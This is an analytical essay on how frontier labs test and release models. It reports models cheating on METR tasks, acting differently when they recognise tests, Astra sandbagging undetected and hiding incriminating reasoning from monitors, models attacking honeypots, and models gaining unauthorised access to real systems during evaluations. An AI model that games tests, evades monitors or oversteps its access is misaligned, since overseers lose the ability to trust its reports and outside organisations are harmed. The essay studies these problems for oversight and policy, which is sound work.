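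The finding about AI research relies less on test scores than it once would have. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complains that models now score so near the maximum on Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests no longer separate them. In February, thezvi had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey after its tests could no longer rule out a higher risk level for Opus 4.6. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic looked at whether AI had doubled the pace of its work. This is closer to what the company wants to know, but it still requires an estimate of how fast the company would have worked without AI.

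METR (2026) provides some outside evidence on whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic. METR had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. It did not check any threshold in Anthropic's policy or assess the model's alignment, so its results support only the finding about research.

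The "low" rating for misalignment rests on several claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), including that models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that known misalignment will probably do little harm, and that safeguards would probably prevent it from causing a catastrophe. Another claim is that models are "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned across many situations without the company knowing. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. From each line of evidence, it concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

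Several weak pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion if they are independent. If each of four pieces halved the odds of hidden misalignment, together they would reduce the odds to a sixteenth of their original value. But experience with earlier models comes partly from the same kinds of tests as the current alignment assessment. If models behave unusually well in all such tests, both pieces of evidence are weaker than they look, and the odds fall by less. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations and concedes there that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

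### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose testers run a model 300 times and it never misbehaves. This doesn't mean that its failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)^300

Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Here

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one in 20 such tests would come out clean. A quick approximation for any number of clean runs is 3 divided by the number of runs.

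A 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but testers can't establish that from 300 runs. They would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to lower the bound to one in 10,000, and about 3 million to lower it to one in a million.

Failures this rare do occur. Transformer gives a failure rate of 0.00251, or about one in 400, for a simulation of coding tasks by OpenAI's staff. At that rate, a team running 300 independent tests would have a 47% chance of seeing no failures, but a million similar tasks would produce about 2,500.

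In practice, test runs are seldom independent. A team might get its 300 runs by repeating each of 30 scenarios 10 times. If the model behaves the same way every time it meets a given scenario, the repeats add no information, so the team effectively has 30 results and the upper bound is 9.5%. Most cases fall between full independence and identical repeats, and evaluators can get a better estimate by measuring how much behaviour varies within and between scenarios.

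The scenarios also seldom resemble typical use. Testers write many of them to provoke failures, so failures may be more common in the tests than in ordinary work. But users bring tools, documents and long projects that testers did not anticipate. An attacker looks for the rare input that makes the model fail and then uses it repeatedly, so the average failure rate on ordinary requests is a poor measure of that risk.

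OpenAI came closer to ordinary use by simulating more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. With so many tasks, OpenAI could measure much rarer behaviour than it could with 300 tests. However, its staff use the model differently from the public, and the count includes only misbehaviour that the monitor flagged.

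### When the score depends on how testers treat cheating

METR had a more basic problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, because it couldn't agree on one number for what the model had done. METR measures ability as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It runs the model on tasks of many lengths and estimates where the success rate crosses 50%.

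GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. Instead of solving some of the tasks, it exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the instructions ruled out. METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
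| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

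METR did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly more capable at software and research than other leading models, and that it did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That was reasonable, but it means the conclusion came from evidence outside the test METR had set out to run. A model well above the trend would be the hardest to judge this way.

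In November, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

### Models that recognise a test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They reported that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

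Later models have also shown evaluation awareness. *Claude Mythos* (Rathod, 2026), a blog post about the system card for Mythos Preview, puts that model's rate at 29%. The figure isn't directly comparable with 20.6%, because the models faced different tests. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment but gave no rate.

To check whether Opus 4.6 behaves differently when it recognises a test, Anthropic suppressed the model's awareness that it was being tested. Anthropic's finding, quoted by thezvi, was that some kinds of misbehaviour then became modestly more common. This means that at least some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

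The effect on the earlier calculation depends on how much of the model's test awareness evaluators can detect. Suppose a model recognises 29% of 300 tests and always behaves well in those. If testers can identify these runs, they can discard them and keep the other 213, which raises the upper bound only from 1% to 1.4%. If the model also recognises many of the remaining tests but writes nothing about it, testers can't tell how many runs to discard. Hundreds of good results may then provide very little evidence about its ordinary behaviour.

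### Reasoning that reveals less

Evaluators have relied on models' written reasoning to catch this kind of problem. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose (sandbagging), and it also found many cases of cheating.

That check works less well on Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card on a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models across most output lengths. According to OpenAI's safety overview, Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and has more control over what it writes there. The news site Forkast reports that a measure of this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%.

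OpenAI also told Astra to underperform in evaluations while avoiding detection, and the model succeeded. This makes the results of capability tests less trustworthy, as well as those of alignment tests. Better tools and more attempts usually improve a model's results, but they may not reveal its ability if it deliberately underperforms. If monitors also miss the deliberate failure, evaluators may mistake it for a lack of ability.

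Astra may be safer than these findings suggest. OpenAI obtained most of them by instructing Astra to evade its monitors, and a model that can do this on request may never do it unprompted. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, which suggests that evasion may mostly be possible on tasks that need little reasoning. Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's alignment tests.

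But the two sets of results affect each other. Astra may have received half as many flags in the simulated coding tasks because it misbehaved less, or partly because its reasoning revealed less of the misbehaviour. METR had anticipated this problem in June. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI could evidently detect the misbehaviour. But it said a later model with far fewer visible faults could worry it more, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

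The best evidence on this point comes from tests that look at what a model did, regardless of what it wrote beforehand. In OpenAI's honeypot test, GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked the security systems and Astra never did. Less revealing reasoning can't easily explain that difference, although Astra could have recognised the honeypots as tests. OpenAI has concluded that it needs ways to check alignment that don't depend on the model's chain of thought. METR thinks that ordinary testing before release can't establish whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, and that evaluators would need deep access to a lab's internal systems to find out.

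### Which results can decide a release by rule

A lab can use a fixed rule when a single result is enough to show that the rule's condition has been met. Once Astra had produced working attacks on well-protected systems, a low score on another test could not show that it lacked the ability. A rule can require Critical-level safeguards on the basis of that result alone. A lab can also decide in advance that a confirmed critical jailbreak will stop a release until someone fixes it, or that staff may not use a model that fails a stated alignment test. People still have to confirm that the result is real, but they don't have to weigh it against the benefits of releasing the model.

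Clean results are harder to turn into rules. A lab can require 30,000 runs without a certain failure, and anyone can check whether the model met that standard. But it takes judgement to decide whether the runs resemble real use, whether the graders would have noticed a failure and whether the model recognised the tests. It also takes judgement to conclude that a model falls just short of a capability threshold, particularly if that finding depends on weak elicitation or on a comparison with an earlier model. The "low" rating for misalignment requires the most judgement because it combines test results with estimates of what the tests could have missed.

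A lab could also make it a rule that when a measurement breaks down, as METR's did, it will treat the model as above the threshold unless the evidence shows that it is below. This would keep evaluators from treating a failed measurement as reassuring. It would also impose expensive safeguards on some models that don't need them, and someone would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

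## Who decides whether a model is released?

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision to release a model. The Safety Advisory Group normally reviews the evidence first and recommends what to do, but company leadership can reject its advice or decide without it. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

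The roles may change. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In November the company still described the advisory group and the board committee as part of its process.

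### What the Preparedness Framework covers

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It handles lesser harms through other parts of its safety work. The flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025 would probably not count as severe harm.

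Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release outside the company needs a review, as does any agent for staff use only that substantially advances what AI can do. An existing model needs a new review if OpenAI changes the conditions of its release enough to outdate the earlier reports, for example by letting people download the model. A minor update needs one only if it makes the model unexpectedly more capable. The advisory group decides unclear cases, but only if someone notices the change and brings it to the group.

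### How the Safety Advisory Group works

OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them. The chair makes final decisions when needed, so the group can produce a recommendation even when its members disagree.

The group works mainly from two reports. One, the Capabilities Report, gives the results of automated tests that staff run before a covered release, along with anything that should affect how the group reads them. Each test approximates a dangerous ability, and OpenAI sets a score for it in advance, called an indicative threshold. Reaching that score suggests that the model may have reached the High or Critical level. The group can then conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red teaming, an outside evaluation or a laboratory study.

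If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. In it, staff list the ways the model could cause severe harm, match each to safeguards, report how well those safeguards work, and estimate the risk that remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stricter conditions. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

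The recommendation then goes to the chief executive or the designated decision-maker, who can approve or reject it, or accept a risk that the group thinks is too high. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board may reverse the decision or order a different course of action, but its approval isn't required before every release.

OpenAI's proposed rules for frontier training runs would give several senior leaders a veto. The two processes compare as follows:

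| | Releasing a model | Continuing a frontier training run |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Staff who prepare the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | The training team, with a dissenting report from someone on another team |
| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group | The training team, which has to argue that continuing is safe |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a designated person | Senior leaders, including a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist |
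| Who oversees | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The same committee, which oversees decisions at every stage |
| What happens if they disagree | The chief executive's decision stands unless the board reverses it | A veto by any one of the senior leaders stops the run |

Under these rules, the head of safety could stop a training run but could only advise against releasing the finished model. OpenAI published its training guidelines while it was still turning them into a formal framework, so the final version may divide authority differently.

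### Who can change the standard

The group also reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, but leadership makes the final decision on these too. That authority matters most for Critical models, because in April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards they would need. It committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified those safeguards, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

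By August 2026, OpenAI thought Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards and prepared another version of the framework. In a 1 September post, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and described the safeguards it required. The company was therefore working out the standard when it already had a model that would have to meet it. The safeguards may still have been adequate, but a company in that position has a commercial reason to choose a standard its model can pass.

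OpenAI can also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. To judge the risk, OpenAI has to estimate how much extra harm another dangerous model would cause when one is already available, and the people making that estimate work for a company that is losing customers to the competitor.

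### Reviews at each stage

The Preparedness Framework concentrates on deployment, while the stage reviews that OpenAI described in November 2026 also cover earlier stages of a model's development. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that each review covers both the model and its safeguards, and that OpenAI may stop training or decide against release if the evidence is insufficient.

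| Stage | Use of the model | Main tests and protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | No internet connection, several layers of isolation, and monitoring of all frontier models |
| Internal deployment | Everyday work by staff, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Tests of alignment and monitorability before the stage begins, then misuse classifiers and monitoring |
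| External deployment | Use by people and organisations outside OpenAI | More alignment and safety tests, automated attacks on the safeguards, and outside testing of the most capable models |

OpenAI isolates models during research because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Before staff take a model out of isolation for internal deployment, the company tests it for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. It also replays records of staff work with Codex, its coding tool, to see how the new model would behave on similar tasks.

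The evidence from internal deployment then informs the decision about public release. Reviewers re-examine the warnings that monitors raised while staff were using the model, and check whether its behaviour has changed. This gives them information about real work that they could not get from laboratory tests. They have less evidence if staff use the model only briefly or for a narrow range of tasks.

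According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group "may" check decisions at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The Preparedness Framework routinely includes the group's review of a covered release, so the November arrangement seems to leave more choice about when to involve the group at the earlier stages. A team moving a model from research to internal use might make a consequential decision without the group, unless the model is one of the advanced internal agents the framework covers.

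### When OpenAI replaces judgement with a rule

The Hugging Face breach in July showed what can go wrong when people decide case by case which models need close supervision. Monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system samples every token a model produces and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing cost. A researcher who thinks a model is harmless can no longer leave the monitor off to save that cost, although somebody still has to judge whether a new model is at least as capable as Sol.

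On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet through a network misconfiguration, and the response shows how long a human decision can take. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and that a person began checking it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours, so most of the delay came after the human check began.

OpenAI's Control Room system can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That would have saved little time in September if people spent most of those hours working out what had happened and whether to stop the run. OpenAI has made the stop automatic for this particular danger. If monitors detect that a model in research has reached the internet, the system halts the work and calls the security team. A false alarm can therefore interrupt an expensive run before anyone has checked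 the alarm.

### What the Head of Safety Systems can do

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still its foundation for managing the most serious risks.

OpenAI's governance framework mentions the Head of Safety Systems once, in a list of people and groups who may propose updates to the document, and gives the role no duty to approve, reject or delay a release. The others on the list are the Safety Advisory Group, the Head of Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. OpenAI's legal department runs the update process, and important changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee for oversight.

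The Preparedness Framework also makes the "safety organization leader" a partner of the Safety Advisory Group in overseeing how the company designs and follows the framework. That person can influence which tests staff develop and how carefully they run them, but does not have a separate vote on release. Leadership could also appoint a safety leader to the advisory group. The role may therefore carry considerable practical influence, but it does not change the chief executive's formal authority.

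The governance framework sets a lower bar for the harms OpenAI must consider. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI won't deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company must write down why, including foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold.

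Suppose OpenAI considers a model acceptable because its classifiers stop nearly all attempts to get help with cyberattacks. The company might record that this reasoning would fail if someone published a reliable way around the classifiers. If that happened, staff could cite the record and ask for a new decision. Without the record, they would first have to argue about whether the release had depended on the classifiers.

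### Anthropic and the other labs

Anthropic's equivalent of the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for carrying out. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate.

Under the pledge, Anthropic's leaders could disagree about whether safeguards were adequate, but once they accepted that the safeguards fell short, their own policy required them to pause. Without the pledge, they can still pause, but they can also decide that other considerations justify continuing. A safety reviewer who wants to stop a project now has to persuade them both that the safeguards are inadequate and that this is a good enough reason to stop.

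Such a pledge is useful mainly because it still applies when the people who made it would prefer to continue. A reasonable argument for removing it is that if Anthropic stopped while less careful competitors continued, the most capable models might come from companies with weaker safeguards. But any lab can make this argument about its rivals, and the argument is most tempting when a pause would be expensive.

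METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in a version from before Anthropic's change, compares the policies of many developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had capability thresholds. xAI relied heavily on numerical benchmarks to assess its models, while most of the others did not. METR also warns that the policies differ despite their common elements. Two labs with similar thresholds could still have different people make the final decision, so OpenAI's division of authority does not show how the other four make decisions.

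xAI's approach leaves less room for argument about a result. If a policy requires stronger safeguards above a score of 60%, a model that scores 62% needs them. But people still choose the benchmark and the passing score, and they decide how hard to try to bring out the model's full ability. OpenAI's process has these choices too, along with several others that come after the test.

### One test result, from evaluator to chief executive

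OpenAI tested Astra on 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In a hypothetical similar test of a later model, OpenAI has set an indicative threshold of 12 working attacks out of 20, and the model produces 11. The threshold and result are invented, but the steps follow the Preparedness Framework.

The evaluators make several choices before they get this result. OpenAI requires them to use the model's most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version that rarely refuses, but it doesn't fix the number of attempts for every test. Suppose the model succeeds on 11 flaws when it has one attempt at each, but on 14 when it has five. The second figure, which is above the threshold, better represents an attacker who can keep trying. The evaluators may have had a good reason to allow only one attempt, such as keeping the result comparable with earlier models, but that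 choice put the model below the threshold.

Someone then writes the Capabilities Report. One version might give the result as 11 out of 20 and note that this is below the threshold. Another might add that the model reached 14 with more attempts and came close on two other flaws. Both are accurate, but a busy reader would probably be reassured by the first and worried by the second. If the 20 flaws are a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval for the single-attempt success rate is about 34% to 74%, so the test can't show whether the true rate is above or below the 60% threshold.

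The Safety Advisory Group decides what the result means. It makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence and can ask for a deep dive. OpenAI doesn't require it to treat 12 successes as proof of danger or to rule out danger at 11. OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's ability as a lower bound, so 11 out of 20 may understate what the model can do. It has also treated models as above a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it. The group could do the same here, or conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend no further action. If the members disagree, the chair's view may decide the outcome.

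Suppose the group asks for a deep dive and experts find that the model has crossed the threshold. Staff then prepare a Safeguards Report showing that the classifiers stop 98% of attempts to get help with attacks. The group has to decide whether this "sufficiently minimizes" the risk. Staff choose how to measure each safeguard and what level of performance it needs, but there is no general formula for how much remaining risk is acceptable. A 2% failure rate might be tolerable if OpenAI bans attackers after a few attempts. It is much more worrying if an attacker can open a new account each time, because 100 independent attempts would then have an 87% chance of getting through at least once.

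The group might recommend that only vetted security researchers receive the model for the first three months. The chief executive could follow this advice, release the model to all paying customers immediately, hold it back entirely, or ask another executive to decide. Whoever decides may rely on factors the group did not assess, such as what competitors have released or how long customers have been waiting.

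Earlier choices can matter just as much as the final decision, which is the easiest part of this process to identify and probably gets the most attention. If the evaluators allow only one attempt, the report leaves out the better result, and the group accepts the low score, then the model goes ahead with a favourable recommendation and the chief executive never has to overrule anyone.

### Should executives have the last word?

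OpenAI can release a model even if its reviewers find it too dangerous, which is the obvious objection to its arrangement. OpenAI states in the framework that the Safety Advisory Group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also chooses the group's members, decides each year whether to keep them, and controls the money for safeguards. A reviewer who often recommends delay may reasonably wonder whether they will be reappointed, even if nobody threatens them.

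In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegation concerns OpenAI's general priorities and is not evidence that an executive overruled the advisory group on a particular release. But if it is right, giving executives the final decision is riskier, because the same priorities would affect their judgment.

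One argument for executive control is that it makes the same leaders responsible for accepting risks and paying for safeguards. OpenAI's framework sets out this arrangement but doesn't defend it at length. A chief executive who wants to release a model can hire more investigators or spend more on monitoring, while an advisory group can only ask for these things. Giving the group power to block releases would also make it harder to establish who was at fault if something went wrong with a model it had approved, because executives could blame the group.

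Reviewers can make bad decisions too. Suppose a release has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a three-month delay would remove that risk but cost the company and its users $500 million. The delay would cost more than the $200 million of expected harm it prevents. A reviewer whose only job is to prevent harm might still recommend the delay. A chief executive is in a better position to weigh both the harm and the cost of delay.

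By the same calculation, executives may be too willing to release a model. If the chance of harm rises to 10%, the expected harm is $1 billion, twice the cost of delay. But if the company would bear only a fifth of the harm and $300 million of the cost of delay, it can expect to lose $200 million by releasing the model and $300 million by delaying. An executive who counts only the company's costs will release the model, even though a delay would be better overall. Legal liability and damage to its reputation make the company bear more of the harm, but they may not make it bear all of a harm large enough to bankrupt it.

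The argument from responsibility is therefore only as strong as the means of holding executives responsible. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, but for a public release it may have to act quickly, because withdrawing a model won't undo an attack that has already happened or remove copies that people have downloaded. Requiring the board to approve any release the advisory group opposes would deal with this problem. Executives would still make routine decisions, and only disputed ones would take longer.

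OpenAI seems willing to accept some delay in return for better evidence. According to IT之家, the company acknowledged in its November post that requiring safety cases would slow its releases but said they would give it more confidence in moving ahead. Its proposed veto over training runs goes further. Vetoing a release would sometimes be more expensive than vetoing a training run, because customers and investors may already expect the product. That expense also makes it hard for executives to judge the evidence impartially.

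Reviewers who have no veto could still be harder to ignore if their advice is disclosed. OpenAI records the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of its recommendation, except for highly sensitive information. For major releases, the company promises to publish its test results and its reasons for releasing the model. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation, so an employee may be able to find out that the chief executive overruled the group even if the public is not told.

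## What happened when tests argued against a release?

Labs seldom disclose disagreements between the people who test a model and the people who release it. OpenAI came closest in May 2025, when it explained why it had shipped a version of GPT-4o that flattered users after some of its testers had expressed doubts. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese lab Z.ai held models back, mostly because of the models' cybersecurity capabilities.

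### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had given GPT-4o five major updates in about a year, each with new post-training. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the April update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. For that update, staff combined several changes that they had tested separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that it believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

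Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 2 points lower in user ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the frank answer leads by 0.4 (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). A change that shifts 10% of the weight to user ratings cuts the lead to 0.1. A second such shift puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. Someone who tested either change alone would have found the frank answer still ahead.

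Most of the evidence favoured launching the update. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares how different groups of users respond to different versions, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training, so extra flattery could register as an improvement.

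Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model warned that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the testers explicitly identified flattery, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for a while, but OpenAI's pre-deployment checks did not test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and false statements, but used those results mainly to track progress.

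OpenAI considered withholding the update because of the testers' impressions, but decided to launch it since users had responded well. It did not name the people who made the decision. The Safety Advisory Group may not have been involved, because flattery is not among the severe harms it reviews.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. They changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

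OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and changed its rules. It committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even if the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. It also began adding tests for flattery, planned a trial phase for volunteers in some cases, and promised to announce subtle updates as well as major ones. Someone still has to decide how much unease should stop a launch. Testers will sometimes feel uneasy about a harmless update, and a company that blocked every such update would improve its products very slowly.

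This account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the episode as an honest mistake. But its admission that testers had sensed a problem before launch is probably reliable, because a company would be unlikely to invent that. Outsiders can't check how strongly the testers expressed their doubts or how senior the people who heard them were.

Earlier that month, the Financial Times, partly citing unnamed sources, had reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's preparedness chief, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

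Heidecke's reply is reasonable for automated tests, because a lab can repeat thousands of them overnight. It is weaker for testing by hand. Automated tests of the GPT-4o update found nothing wrong, and the only warning came from people who tried the model themselves. With another week, those testers might have worked out what bothered them, or they might have kept arguing about tone. OpenAI did not mention a lack of time in its explanation.

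### Claude Mythos Preview

A year later, in early April 2026, Anthropic said it would not publicly release Claude Mythos Preview because of cybersecurity concerns, Gizmodo reports. Anthropic's biological tests had placed the model below the company's higher threshold, so it was the model's hacking ability that limited the release.

Around the same time, Anthropic moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to work on security, reliability and privacy. The company said this work took precedence over other work, including research, where necessary. Gizmodo notes the timing but does not report that the finding about Mythos caused the move. If it did, the finding led Anthropic to divert many employees from other work as well as give up sales of one model.

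Gizmodo does not name the people who made the decision, and the only support for the stated reason is Anthropic's own account. Outside evidence would be useful because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release also advertises how capable the model is. Anthropic's account may still be true, and withholding a product is an expensive way to advertise it.

Anthropic later began selling most of such a model's capabilities by reserving Mythos 5.1 for vetted users and offering Fable 5.1 to everyone else.

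### Tests that harmed outsiders

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards, so the model they test can be more dangerous than the one released to customers. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face and four other, unnamed services (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said more than 1,000 AI agents were involved, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

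OpenAI says in its September account of Astra that retrospective testing suggests the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If that is right, the risk from these models before release came from the safety test, and it was greatest for third parties who had not consented to it.

Safeguards can also make defence harder when they block investigators as well as attackers. When Hugging Face's staff investigated the breach, the guardrails on leading American models stopped those models from helping, so the staff used Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

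Anthropic had similar incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic investigated them with Irregular, an AI security company, and reached two of the three affected organisations, neither of which had noticed anything. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's tests. In all four cases, the models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards.

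After these incidents, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests aimed at the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. This tests whether a model gives up, as it should, or looks for a solution outside the exercise. Anthropic says that finding the most worrying behaviour before release is still difficult.

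Both companies stopped some work after the incidents:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What it paused | Certain frontier training, including some of Astra's | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, its own cyber tests, and higher-risk reinforcement learning |
| For how long | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its large frontier run | Several weeks, but only briefly for its own tests |
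| What stayed paused | Some smaller experimental training runs | Some high-risk training environments, until staff reviewed them or improved the monitoring |
| When it told the public | 18 August | 31 August |

Reuters wrote that Anthropic's outside tests had restarted by the end of August, but Gizmodo wrote that Anthropic had not said when the pause would end.

The timing of their announcements affected how OpenAI and Anthropic looked. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic, which had insisted a few days earlier that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. But Anthropic's pauses followed incidents in July and lasted several weeks, so some were probably in force when it said this. Anthropic may have meant only that it didn't need to slow its work overall. Even so, anyone comparing the companies in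 mid-August would have thought that only OpenAI had paused anything. In September, Fortune reporter Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second leading lab to reveal a pause, but labs may not reveal pauses in the order they start them.

OpenAI paused again in September, for 11 days, after a research model in training gained limited internet access.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was testing Astra while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack. On the evening of 6 August, after a few days of evaluations and expert assessments, staff concluded that they could not rule out Critical cyber ability. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

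Under OpenAI's definition, a model has Critical cyber ability if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI acted before it had settled whether Astra met either condition. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests. OpenAI did not confirm the finding until 1 September, so waiting for proof would have meant developing a possibly Critical model under weaker security for several more weeks.

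Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the Astra delay possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had already kept Mythos from the public over such concerns in April, so Astra would be the first only among models whose development a lab slowed. It is also unclear how much of the delay the finding caused. Fortune (2026) reported that the release was already a few weeks late because of the pauses, some of which resulted from the Hugging Face attack.

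OpenAI decided it could release Astra if only a small group of testers initially had access to its full cyber abilities. Fortune reports that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. The wider rollout began on 3 September.

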